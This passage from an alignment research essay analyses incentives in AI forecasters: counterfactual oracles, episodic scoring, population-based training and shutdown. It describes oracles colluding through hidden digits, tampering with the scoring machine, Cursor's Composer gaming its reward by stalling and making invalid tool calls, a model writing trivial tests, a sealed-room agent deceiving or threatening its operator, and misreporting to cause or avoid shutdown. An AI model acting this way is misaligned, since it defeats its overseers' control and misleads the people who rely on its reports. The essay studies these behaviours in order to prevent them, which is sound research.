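If ε is the probability of erasure, the expected reward for an answer o is

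ε × E[S(F, o) | erased] + (1 − ε) × 0.

The second term is zero whatever the answer. The factor ε makes the first term smaller but doesn't change which answer is best. So the oracle's best answer is the one that maximizes its average score in the erased cases. With a proper rule, that answer is E[F | erased], the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer.

A proper rule guarantees this only if the report does not change the outcome. Erasure meets that condition because nobody reads an erased answer, so E[F | erased] is the same whatever the oracle wrote.

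When every forecast was scored, the newspaper's AI scored best by announcing that a run was certain. Suppose it is now a counterfactual oracle, and the chance of a run is 20 percent when the newspaper prints no forecast. Under the quadratic rule, either forecast earns nothing if depositors read it. If the forecast is erased, announcing a certain run earns −0.60 on average, while a forecast of 20 percent earns 0.68. With a 1 percent chance of erasure, the expected rewards are −0.006 and 0.0068, so the AI does better with the honest forecast.

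For the bank, three different public forecasts would each have been accurate, while for some patients at the hospital in the previous section, no forecast would have been. A counterfactual oracle avoids both problems because E[F | erased] is always a single number. If the hospital gives no extra care when it has no forecast, the oracle will forecast a 90 percent chance of death for those patients, and the hospital can then act to prevent their deaths. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want this kind of warning, which proves false because somebody acted on it.

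The oracle can also answer more complicated questions, such as which of several outcomes is most likely and how likely it is. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a scoring rule under which the average score for an honest answer rises with the stated probability o, for example as o². In the erased cases, an honest probability of 0.5 for the named outcome then earns 0.25 on average, while an honest 0.3 for a less likely outcome earns 0.09. The oracle therefore does best by naming the most likely outcome and giving its true probability.

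### Causal diagrams of the design

Everitt and colleagues represent the design with two causal influence diagrams, one for read mode, in which people see the answer, and one for reward mode, in which the machine scores it. The draw determines which mode applies.

| Arrow | Ordinary published forecast | Read mode | Reward mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer → world | Yes | Yes | No |
| World → score | Yes | No | Yes |
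| Answer → score | Yes | No | Yes |

In read mode the score is always zero, so nothing affects it. In reward mode the world affects the score, but the answer doesn't affect the world. Neither diagram has a path from the answer through the world to the score, so neither admits an instrumental control incentive on the world. Because the answer is erased, the reward-mode diagram has the same arrows as the earlier diagram of an archived question, even though the question is live.

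A single diagram covering both modes would be misleading. It would include an arrow from answer to world for read mode and an arrow from world to score for reward mode, which together form the forbidden path. The path criterion would then indicate a possible incentive, even though the two arrows never operate on the same occasion.

In their comparison of safety proposals, Everitt and colleagues use a twin network to avoid the problem. This is a diagram that shows the actual world, where people read the answer, next to a hypothetical copy where nobody does. The score depends only on the copy, so the answer can change the actual world without affecting the score. The random erasures achieve this in practice, because each erased episode lets the operator observe the hypothetical world directly.

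### The price of a counterfactual answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on the profits of 26 fictional companies. Their oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and its only input was the company's identity. When nobody read the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. When people read it, investors and consumers reacted, and the profit became 0.7 times that baseline plus 0.6 times the forecast.

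The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published forecasts. Company 20, for example, has a baseline profit of 6. The trained oracle forecasts 6, people read the forecast, and the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A public forecast would have to be 10.5 to come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. For every company with a positive baseline, the actual profit is 30 percent above the published forecast. If people ask about all the companies equally often, a perfectly trained oracle's published forecasts have an average squared error of about 19.

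The oracle therefore correctly predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but the operator needs to know what will happen once people have read it. An operator who knows how investors react can correct for this by multiplying each forecast by 1.3, but this works only if the corrected forecast stays private. Publishing the corrected figure of 7.8 would raise the profit to 8.88, and repeatedly correcting and publishing the forecast would move it toward 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was meant to avoid.

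The experiment demonstrates this drawback but is a weak test of safety. The network only maps 26 inputs to 26 numbers, so it can't plan to manipulate investors, and it would have learned the same forecasts from an archive of baseline profits.

### Erasing answers only in the model

In Holtman's variant, the operator never has to hide an answer. The system has a learning model of the real world, including the people who read the oracle's answers. It also has a planning model, which is identical except that the people in it always see a blank screen. The system finds the answer that would best match events in the planning model, then shows that answer to real people.

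The operator can therefore read every answer, but the system has less to learn from. It has to predict what people do after seeing a blank screen, which they never see in practice. Holtman describes the erasures in the original design as a kind of exploration, because they supply the missing observations. He suggests using occasions when people received an answer to some other question, which gave them no more information about the current question than a blank screen would. This works for unrelated questions but less well for banks, because a forecast about one bank may lead depositors to withdraw money from another.

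The variant also requires a system that plans with an explicit model, so that designers can edit the model without changing the rest of the system. A single neural network has no separate planning model to edit, so its developers would need to shape its answers through the training data.

### Erasure as a way to choose training data

For such a network, the design is close to ordinary practice. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, identifies three essential features:

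- The model learns by supervised training, from outcomes that its answers did not affect.
- It keeps learning after deployment, so it can adjust as the world changes.
- Developers choose the training episodes at random.

In this reading, "erasure" means that the draw has selected the current episode for training. The reward is also optional. Christiano asked whether a simple sequence predictor could replace it, and Armstrong (2019) answered in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it could.

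Dai credits the argument for random selection to Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Models often fail after deployment because conditions change or because they relied on patterns that held only in the training data. Christiano proposes to keep labelling a random sample of the questions the deployed model receives, drawn after the model has answered. If the model can't predict which questions will be used for training, it can't treat them differently from the rest, so good behaviour on those questions implies good behaviour on the others. Christiano expects less demanding methods to be enough in most cases and values this one mainly as evidence that a robust solution exists.

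Random selection also gives erasures an advantage over archived questions, on which a manipulative predictor and an honest one give the same answers. On live questions with erasures, manipulation lowers the predictor's score. Suppose a crowdfunding campaign has a 50 percent chance of success when the website shows no forecast. A predictor that answers 80 percent to attract donors averages 0.32 on its erased answers, while one that answers 50 percent averages 0.50. The manipulative predictor can't answer differently on the scored questions, because they are drawn after it answers. The best-scoring answers are those of the consequence-blind predictor that Rubi and Johannes describe, although a predictor that understands its own influence could learn to give them too.

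Christiano's guarantee covers only the behaviour that the score measures. The score covers all of a one-number answer, but in a long report the scoring machine may check the forecasts and miss a misleading paragraph that only readers would notice. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, addresses this by restricting answers to a short list, though it is safe only if the oracle's goal doesn't extend beyond its next answer.

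The main practical drawback is a shortage of training data. With a 1 percent chance of erasure, the operator needs about 100 queries for each scored answer. Matching the roughly 7,000 questions in Turtel and colleagues' training set would take about 700,000 queries. Raising the chance of erasure to 10 percent would reduce this to about 70,000, but the operator would lose a tenth of the answers. The operator also can't score an answer until the event is settled.

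Developers would need fewer erasures if they trained the model on past questions first and used erasures only to keep it up to date. Christiano adds that a sophisticated learner can learn from unlabelled questions, so he doesn't expect the shortage of labels to rule out the method. The operator will be tempted to train on the other 99 forecasts as well, but those forecasts may have helped to cause the outcomes they are scored against, so this would bring back the incentive to influence outcomes.

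### Several oracles at once

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to put the same question to a second oracle after the first oracle's answer is erased. The first oracle may predict that they will, and its best answer then describes a world in which people probably read the second oracle's answer, whereas the operator wanted to know what would happen if people read neither.

The company example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose two oracles forecast company 20's profit, each with its own 1 percent chance of erasure, and investors read whichever answer survives. When the draw erases the first oracle's answer, there is a 99 percent chance that investors read the second oracle's forecast, x, which makes the profit 4.2 + 0.6x. There is a 1 percent chance that they read nothing and the profit is 6. If both oracles give the same answer, it has to satisfy

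x = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6x) + 0.01 × 6,

which gives x ≈ 10.4. This is almost the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5. Neither oracle gains by influencing investors, because each is only predicting the effect of the other's forecast. For the newspaper's bank, with a 20 percent chance of a run when nobody reads a forecast, two such oracles could settle at about 88 percent.

An operator who runs both oracles can solve this by using one draw for both, so that their answers to the same question disappear together. Both then forecast a profit of 6. But no operator can erase a competitor's forecasts. If many newspapers publish predictions about the same bank, the outcome on days when one paper's forecast is erased will still reflect what the others printed. The problem is worse for long-range questions, because an oracle that forecasts a year ahead must also predict the effect of everything that other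 oracles publish during the year.

Separate draws also allow collusion, because people may read one oracle's answer when the other's is scored. The first oracle could then help the second by publishing something that makes events more predictable. For instance, it could hide a message in the last digits of its forecast with almost no loss of accuracy. It gains only if the second oracle does the same for it. An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes has no reason to help, but two oracles that reason alike and expect to make the same choice might cooperate. A shared draw prevents this too, since neither answer is public when the other is scored.

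### When people notice the missing answer

An erasure can affect events. If a newspaper prints the forecast chance of a run on a bank every day and then omits it one day, depositors may take the gap as a bad sign. Suppose the gap raises the chance of a run from 20 to 35 percent. Because the AI is scored only on erased answers, its best answer is 35 percent, and the newspaper will print that figure on ordinary days, when there is no gap to alarm depositors. The more people rely on the forecasts, the less an erased day resembles a day in a world that never had them.

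The newspaper could make erasures harder to notice by covering a different selection of banks each day. For questions about what to do, the operator must also decide in advance how to act after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if the operator tests the treatment when the draw erases the answer, because otherwise the machine has no result to score. The test can be a small, careful trial, whereas a decision market sometimes requires bad actions. But some questions have no safe test, since checking an oracle's forecast of how a war would turn out, for example, would require starting the war.

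### Tampering with the score

The design also depends on the oracle being unable to manipulate the automatic system that scores it. Armstrong and O'Rourke state that the oracle has no use for manipulation as long as this condition holds. In the discussion of Dai's post, Turner called this a large assumption. The scoring machine is a physical object that the oracle might affect, so making the machine hard to hack involves the same difficulties as confining the oracle.

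Dai replied that the machine could be very simple, storing the answer with minimal processing and measuring its distance from an outcome that someone else had recorded. That leaves much less to attack than a human reader does. Christiano added that gradient descent would not train a model to hack the machine. A model that hacked its way to a perfect score would stop changing, but the same is true of any other way of interfering with training, so he saw such hacking as a question about what motivates the trained model.

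Dai accepted the point and found that it made the problem harder. Three models could earn the same scores in every episode without tampering:

- One tries to lower the loss that the machine computes, and would hack the machine if it could.
- Another tries to bring its answer close to the recorded outcome, and would change the outcome if it could get out of confinement.
- The third tries to match the outcome while reasoning as if it had no influence over it.

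Only the third kind of agent is safe if confinement fails, and Dai called it a rather unnatural kind for training to produce. Random erasure penalizes a model that tries to influence events through its published answers, but it can't penalize tampering that never happens in training. This problem is more serious for a general-purpose agent that writes and runs code, because it has far more ways to reach the scoring machine than a forecaster that has no tools and answers with one number.

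Someone else might also take over the machine. Dai describes an oracle predicting that a hostile government or another AI will control its training signal by the time its answer is scored. The best-scoring answer is then whatever the new controller will reward, and the present operator may read that answer long before any takeover. Questions that resolve soon reduce this risk, since a forecast for next week gives an attacker only a week to seize the machine.

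## Scoring one episode at a time

A counterfactual oracle answers once and shuts down, so it has no later score to influence. Most predictors answer one question after another, and training can add their scores together or treat them separately. An episode is the period over which training adds scores together. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training only to gain power later, defines it as the unit of time that training directly pressures a model to optimize. Episodic scoring keeps episodes short by scoring each query, or short run of queries, separately, so nothing that happens later counts toward that score.

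An episode's length depends on how training assigns credit, not on where a conversation or contest seems to end. If a developer adjusts a model's Monday forecast using both Monday's and Tuesday's scores, the two days belong to one episode. *Scheming AIs* warns that people move too quickly from "the model wants the reward that training pressures it to maximize" to "the model wants to maximize reward over all time". A model might acquire the second aim, but episodic scoring is meant not to reward it for doing so.

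### Short-sighted or consequence-blind

A short-sighted predictor optimizes only its score in the current episode, whereas a consequence-blind one ignores its own influence. The two are easy to confuse because either property seems to remove the incentive to meddle.

Suppose a predictor publishes forecasts about petrol in a small town. This week's question is whether the petrol stations will run dry, and next week's is whether the council will ration petrol. The stations have a 40 percent chance of running dry if nobody reads a forecast, and a published forecast of 40 percent leaves that chance unchanged. A forecast of 90 percent sends drivers rushing to fill their tanks and raises the chance to 90 percent. A forecast of 100 percent causes the same rush, but it also alarms the council so much that rationing becomes certain. Otherwise rationing is a coin flip. Under the quadratic rule, the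 predictor can expect these scores:

| Forecast this week | True chance | Score this week | Best score next week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 40 percent | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 0.82 | 0.50 | 1.32 |
| 100 percent | 90 percent | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.80 |

If training adds the two weeks' scores together, the best forecast is 100 percent, which lowers this week's score by 0.02 and raises next week's by 0.50. Episodic scoring doesn't reward the predictor for next week's gain, so the best forecast becomes 90 percent. But the predictor still causes a rush on the petrol stations, because the rush raises this week's score by 0.30.

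A consequence-blind predictor would publish 40 percent under either way of scoring. Even if it gave next week's score as much weight as this week's, it would not take into account that frightening the council could improve that score. Consequence-blindness therefore prevents both problems in this example, while short-sightedness prevents only one.

### Three conditions

Episodic scoring removes the reward for influencing later events if three conditions hold:

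- The outcome is fixed before anyone reads the answer.
- No later score feeds into the update for that answer.
- Nobody selects among models by their later performance.

When the first condition fails, the predictor's answer can affect the event used to score it, as in the rush for petrol. The predictor can also have more influence when the wait for the outcome is longer. An episode with only one question, such as who will win next year's election, can last a year. The forecast is scored once, but its effects during that year can improve the score.

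If a predictor's reward for one forecast also depends on its later scores, it can gain by giving a less accurate forecast now that leads to an easier question later. A developer could create this incentive by accident, for instance by rewarding every forecast in a month according to the month's average score.

The third condition is the easiest to overlook. A developer might train many copies of a predictor, each on its current score alone, and then keep the copy with the best record. A copy that happened to publish 100 percent in the petrol town would finish with 1.80 points, ahead of a copy that published 90 percent and finished with 1.32. The developer would keep the copy whose forecast frightened the council, although its training never rewarded it for influencing the council.

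### Hidden incentives and population-based training

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this kind of selection in very small learning systems. Their term "auto-induced distributional shift" means that an algorithm's outputs change its later inputs. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the learner behaves as if the incentive were not there. They suspected that a developer could expose a hidden incentive by changing the training procedure, without changing the loss.

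The first test is a prediction problem. At every step, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss at the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number will be exactly zero at the next step. This adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's entire variance from the expected error at the next step, so it lowers the total expected loss whenever that variance is much above 0.25.

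The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move, which it can't see:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did at the previous step, defecting raises its current reward by half a point and lowers its reward at the next step by a full point. A short-sighted learner should always defect, even though this gives it −0.5 per step and always cooperating would give it 0. The researchers wanted the learner to defect, because defection shows that it is ignoring the future.

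Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which regularly overwrote the worst-performing 20 percent of the learners with copies of the best-performing 20 percent, then randomly adjusted settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained only on its current score. Yet in large populations, the learners often made the prediction that lowered their current score in the first test and cooperated in the second. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the dilemma, and found that the effect required a large enough population and frequent selection. A large population is more likely to include a few learners that happen to give up some of their current score for higher future scores, and selection then copies them.

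Selection favoured cooperation even when it took place after every step and used only the latest reward. A learner that starts to defect earns 0.5 once, but at the next step its earlier defection lowers its reward to −0.5. Steady cooperators earn 0, so selection tends to overwrite the defector.

Two control experiments helped separate the causes. In one, an outer training loop rewarded the sum of rewards over a set number of steps. Cooperation appeared only when the sum covered more than one step, which breaks the second condition. The other used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action from experience. It gave future rewards no weight and had no population to select from, but 10 of 30 runs still learned to cooperate most of the time. These learners usually repeated their previous move, so cooperation mostly earned 0 and defection mostly earned −0.5, and their estimates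 attributed a benefit of the previous move to the current one. This failure occurred only from an unusual start, in which the learner had a false record of a bad result from defecting and its first step followed cooperation. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

A forecaster that learns from its own published record could make the same mistake. If it alarms the petrol town every week, last week's alarm makes this week's question easy, but this week's alarm gets the credit for the good score. The three conditions do not rule out this error. A developer can avoid it by comparing several answers to the same question in the same week, because last week's alarm makes them all equally easy to get right.

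Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run several copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner sacrifices its score to improve its surroundings, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in small populations with very frequent selection, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. No Q-learning run cooperated most of the time.

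Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article raised readers' interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership and its interests faster. Above 60 percent accuracy, it produced more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Swapping had no significant effect on this extra change. Krueger and colleagues suggest that swapping is unsuitable here because the copies of the service become different from one another, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another.

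Later tests used language models. *MONA*, whose training method rewards each action separately, includes a task in which a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its program then passed easily. With *MONA*'s method, the model's measured reward was lower, but its programs did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The method replaces later rewards with an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be. If that opinion depends on what the action led to, the model can again learn multi-step tricks, because later results affect the update.

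According to the paper, short-sighted training can't remove the incentive to flatter within a single answer, because a flattering answer that a user prefers to the truth still earns its full reward. Similarly, a forecaster scored one question at a time still scores higher by causing the rush for petrol.

### Designs that depend on short episodes

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle chooses its answers from a list of safe ones, which can be as short as "yes" and "no". The oracle could not talk an operator into releasing it with one such word, but a series of them can spell out any message. For example, the designers might trust any message of up to 5 bits but need 10 bits for a question with 1,024 possible answers. If they ask for the answer in two halves, each half is on the safe list, but the combination may not be safe. An oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions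 could plan an unsafe combination, so Armstrong and O'Rourke call episodic reward crucial to the design. They allow the second half only if the operator can grade the first half and finish with it before asking for the second.

People read this oracle's answer before the outcome is known, so the design breaks the first condition. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking it which company's shares will do best over the next week. The reward is 1 if the chosen company comes first and 0 if it comes last, with evenly spaced rewards for the ranks in between. Naming a company may lead investors to buy its shares, so the oracle's best choice is the company whose shares would rise most after being named. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not anyone reads it.

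Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a physical way to keep later events out of the score. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door moves, and the agent gets 0 for any steps that remain (the next section covers the incentives this creates). By the time anything the agent said can affect the outside world, its rewards for the episode are final, so taking over the world would not raise its score.

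The agent still has to learn what determines its reward, and its experience may not settle the question. The reward might be the number the operator types, or the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could alter after the door opens. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both theories fit the evidence equally well. An agent that held the second theory might persuade the operator to set off events outside that lead someone to change the stored number.

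Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a theory's initial weight by a number β below 1. They then assume that any sufficiently accurate theory in which rewards depend on the outside effects of the same episode's actions needs more memory than the true theory (the Space Requirements Assumption). The reasoning is that such a theory has to model the room and the outside world at once, whereas the true theory can leave the outside world fixed until the door opens. Under this assumption, they prove that the agent will eventually use only harmless theories, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

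The evidence for the assumption is thin. Among the better agents on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, those in larger environments used more memory. This supports the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it doesn't test rival theories of where a reward comes from. The proof also applies only in the long run. The agent is far too demanding to build because it has to simulate the entire world.

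Inside the room, the agent cares only about the current episode's reward, but it still considers how its actions affect that reward. It gains by convincing the operator, whether or not its arguments are correct. It might also threaten to cause harm outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues consider deception tolerable because operators can learn from their mistakes as long as the agent has no goals outside the room. They think a threat would hardly be credible, since the operator could defeat it by leaving the room and doing nothing.

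A forecaster could work in this room only if it received its score before the door opened, so the operator would have to bring in questions with known answers.

### Forecasters trained on settled questions

Most language-model forecasters in recent work are trained on questions of this kind. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, and in a second experiment added 100,000 machine-written ones. Each question was its own episode, and the reward was minus the squared error. The model went through the questions once, in date order, because repeating them taught it the answers. On 1,265 later questions, a combination of seven forecasts from the trained model had an average squared error of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained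 model and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices.

Mantic, a developer of forecasting systems, trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 settled questions, again with a Brier reward. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where answering 50 percent to every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The final score was slightly above those of the leading general-purpose models in the comparison. Thinking Machines also publishes a recipe, *Forecasting with RL*, that needs only 1,024 training questions.

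In both experiments, researchers gave the model its news. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search for its own evidence in an archive of dated articles. The model forecast each of 1,028 Polymarket events on several dates, seeing only articles published by each date. On later events, many of which had more than two possible outcomes, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better).

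All three projects meet the first condition, because the events were over before training began. They meet the second because they keep later scores out of each update. *AlphaBet* calls a whole series of dates an episode, but it grades each date separately, so each date is an episode in the sense used here. The third condition holds as long as developers compare models on settled questions, as Ye and colleagues did when they chose which saved version to keep. It would fail if a company chose the version that did best in live contests whose forecasts people read.

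*AlphaBet* also has a version that keeps a notebook from one date to the next. Ye and colleagues leave for future work crediting early notes with the later scores they make possible. This would break the second condition, but there is little danger on an archive because an early forecast can change only the notebook. On live questions, the same method could reward the predictor for forecasts that change the event between dates.

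A strictly proper reward can still train a model to give dishonest forecasts if the training step distorts the reward. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares the reward for each attempt at a question with the average over several attempts, then divides the difference by the spread of the rewards. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance and the attempts cluster around 90 percent. Small differences between the attempts affect the score nine times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the spread removes this extra weight. Training then pulls the forecast toward about 99 percent, according to a formula that Ye and colleagues derive for large groups of attempts. In the Polymarket experiment, 39 percent of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale with the division, compared with 8 percent without it. All three projects therefore trained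 without the division.

Developers sometimes also put the scoring rule in the model's instructions. The evaluation prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) explains the scoring formula and includes the instruction "YOU HAVE TO MAXIMIZE YOUR SCORE." This instruction is harmless on a settled question, but it would encourage manipulation if people read the forecast before the event.

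### Systems that learn from live results

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains forecasters on events that have not happened yet. At 8 p.m. each day, a model searches the web and forecasts about 500 events due to settle the next day. The system stores the forecasts, collects the results at 8:30 the following evening, and updates the model with a Brier reward. Three small models became more accurate over eight days of this training.

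The outcomes are undecided when the model answers, so *FutureWorld* satisfies the first condition only while the forecasts stay in storage. If someone published them or traded on them during those 24 hours, the model could earn reward by influencing events. Its web searches also reach the outside world, though they are unlikely to affect tomorrow's weather or football results. Each question's reward counts only toward the attempts at that question, so the second condition holds. For their comparison, Han and colleagues gave every daily version of the model the same 500 questions on the same day, so no version faced easier questions because of its own earlier forecasts.

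In the code editor Cursor, Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next action and shows it as a suggestion before the programmer acts. The programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 25 percent. The company takes about two hours to release a new version and gather data for the next update. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

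This breaks the first condition by design. A programmer who was about to write something else may accept a plausible suggestion, and the model gets the same reward whether it predicted the programmer's action or changed it. Users may welcome the change, since they want help as well as prediction. The full reward also depends on further suggestions that the first may lead to, so some later results count toward the current choice.

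Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that they turn users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. They also compare versions on live users, and in one test the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. Choosing versions by these figures breaks the third condition. If each user stays with one version throughout a test, a version that changes users' habits in its own favour keeps the benefit, as did the learners that Krueger and colleagues left in their own environments. Moving users between versions would work like context swapping, but lasting differences between users could make it less effective, as they did in the simulated news service.

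Composer has already learned to exploit its reward. The developers at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers corrected both problems and argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done. That is plausible for invalid tool calls, which users notice. The argument is less reassuring for gradual changes in what users will accept, because those would raise the reward without causing complaints.

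## Interrupted episodes and the decision to shut the predictor down

Episodic scoring grades each forecast without counting later scores. If training instead adds up the scores for several questions and an operator shuts the predictor down partway, the remaining questions go unscored. A forecast that influences the operator's decision therefore affects the total both through its own accuracy and through how many later questions are scored.

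Suppose a flood agency uses a predictor during a wet month. The agency asks whether the river will stay below the danger mark this week, reads the forecast, and decides whether to keep the predictor on for two more questions. The forecast has no effect on the river, so the predictor can't gain by influencing the event itself. But the causal influence diagram contains this path:

forecast → operator's decision → questions still to be scored → total score

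Another arrow runs directly from the forecast to the total, because the agency scores this week's forecast whatever it decides. The longer path passes through the agency's decision, so by the graphical criterion an instrumental control incentive on that decision is possible. The diagram doesn't show whether the predictor would score better by staying on or by being stopped, because that depends on how the agency counts the questions it never scores.

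Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a standard proposed by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, under which a system should shut down when someone presses the button and should not try to prevent or cause the press. A predictor that tries to do either gives the agency a false forecast about the river. Thorstad also reviews recent observations of language models resisting shutdown, but those models were trained in other ways, so we can infer little from them about what a scoring rule rewards.

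### What one more question is worth

Under the log rule, an honest forecaster who believes an event has probability q expects a score of −H, where

H = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

H is the entropy of the question in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is 0.693 for a coin flip, 0.325 for an event with probability 0.9, and zero for a certainty. A log score is never above zero, so if missed questions count as zero, each further question lowers the expected total unless its answer is certain. The predictor's expected total is then highest if the operator stops it as early as possible.

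Adding a constant c to the score for every scored question keeps the rule strictly proper, because the forecaster gets c whatever she reports, but it makes one more question worth c − H.

If c is above 0.693, every yes-or-no question raises the expected total, so the predictor gains by staying on. If c is zero or negative, no question raises it. For values in between, the effect depends on how uncertain the upcoming questions are. With c = 0.5, a question about an event with probability 0.9 adds 0.175 points and a coin flip subtracts 0.193, so the predictor gains by staying on for easy questions and by being stopped before hard ones.

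The two common forms of the quadratic rule also differ by a constant. In one form, an honest forecaster expects to score at least 0.50 on any yes-or-no question, so staying on always raises its total expected score. Scores in the form that Gneiting and Raftery use are one point lower, so the expected score is never above zero. This difference doesn't change the best forecast on any single question, but it reverses the incentive over shutdown.

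### A misreport that changes the decision

Suppose the predictor believes the river has a 0.9 chance of staying below the danger mark, and the next two questions are coin flips. Reporting 0.6 instead of 0.9 would reverse the agency's decision. The honest forecast has an expected log score of −0.325 and the misreport has −0.551, so misreporting lowers the expected score on this question by 0.226. The two further questions would add 2(c − 0.693) to the expected score.

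A cautious agency keeps the predictor on only while its forecasts are confident, so it leaves the predictor running after a forecast of 0.9 and stops it after a forecast of 0.6. A thrifty agency does the opposite, because it ends the flood watch once the danger seems to have passed.

| Constant c | Value of two more questions | Best report to the cautious agency | Best report to the thrifty agency |
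|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.386 | 0.6, to be stopped | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.014 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.614 | 0.9 | 0.6, to stay on |

Misreporting to be stopped improves the total when 2(0.693 − c) is more than 0.226, which means c is below about 0.58. Misreporting to stay on improves the total when c is above about 0.81. Between those values, honest reporting gets the best total from both agencies.

In general, if the misreport lowers the expected score by D and there are n more questions with average entropy H, honest reporting has the higher expected score as long as c is within D/n of H. With 100 coin flips to come instead of two, c would have to lie between about 0.691 and 0.695. The range also shrinks when a small misreport is enough to change the agency's mind. If reporting 0.89 were enough, the misreport would lower the expected score by only about 0.0005 points.

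Thornley proved a related theorem about agents that can influence their own shutdown button. As Thorstad explains, an agent that prefers what it expects to get if nobody presses the button will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. One of the theorem's six assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it manipulated the button to get them. The predictor here violates this assumption because it can manipulate the button only by making a false forecast, which lowers its score. Honest forecasting can therefore be its best option over a range of values of c.

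### Universal agents and death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) finds the same dependence on a constant in a much more general setting. It studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer could finish its calculations. The probabilities it gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. The paper interprets the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die, meaning that it will observe nothing more and take no further action.

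They prove that such a death has the same value to the agent as entering a state where it gets zero reward forever. Setting aside situations where every action is worth zero, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative. If its rewards are all negative, it seeks death. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. The shift matters because the value of death stays at zero when the other rewards move, although reinforcement learning theorists usually expect such a shift to make no difference.

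In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that the missing probability tracks a chance of death, and suggest that it could instead represent ignorance. They still agree that ending an interaction is equivalent to continuing it with zero reward. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action has a 50 percent chance of giving a reward of 2 and a 50 percent chance of ending the interaction. If the first step has a weight of 1/2 and each later step counts half as much as the one before, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes these values to −2 and −1/3, which makes the risky action better.

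The sealed-room agent that Cohen and colleagues propose never has negative rewards, so it can gain by keeping the operator in the room until the episode ends. If its rewards were shifted below zero, it would instead gain by driving the operator out.

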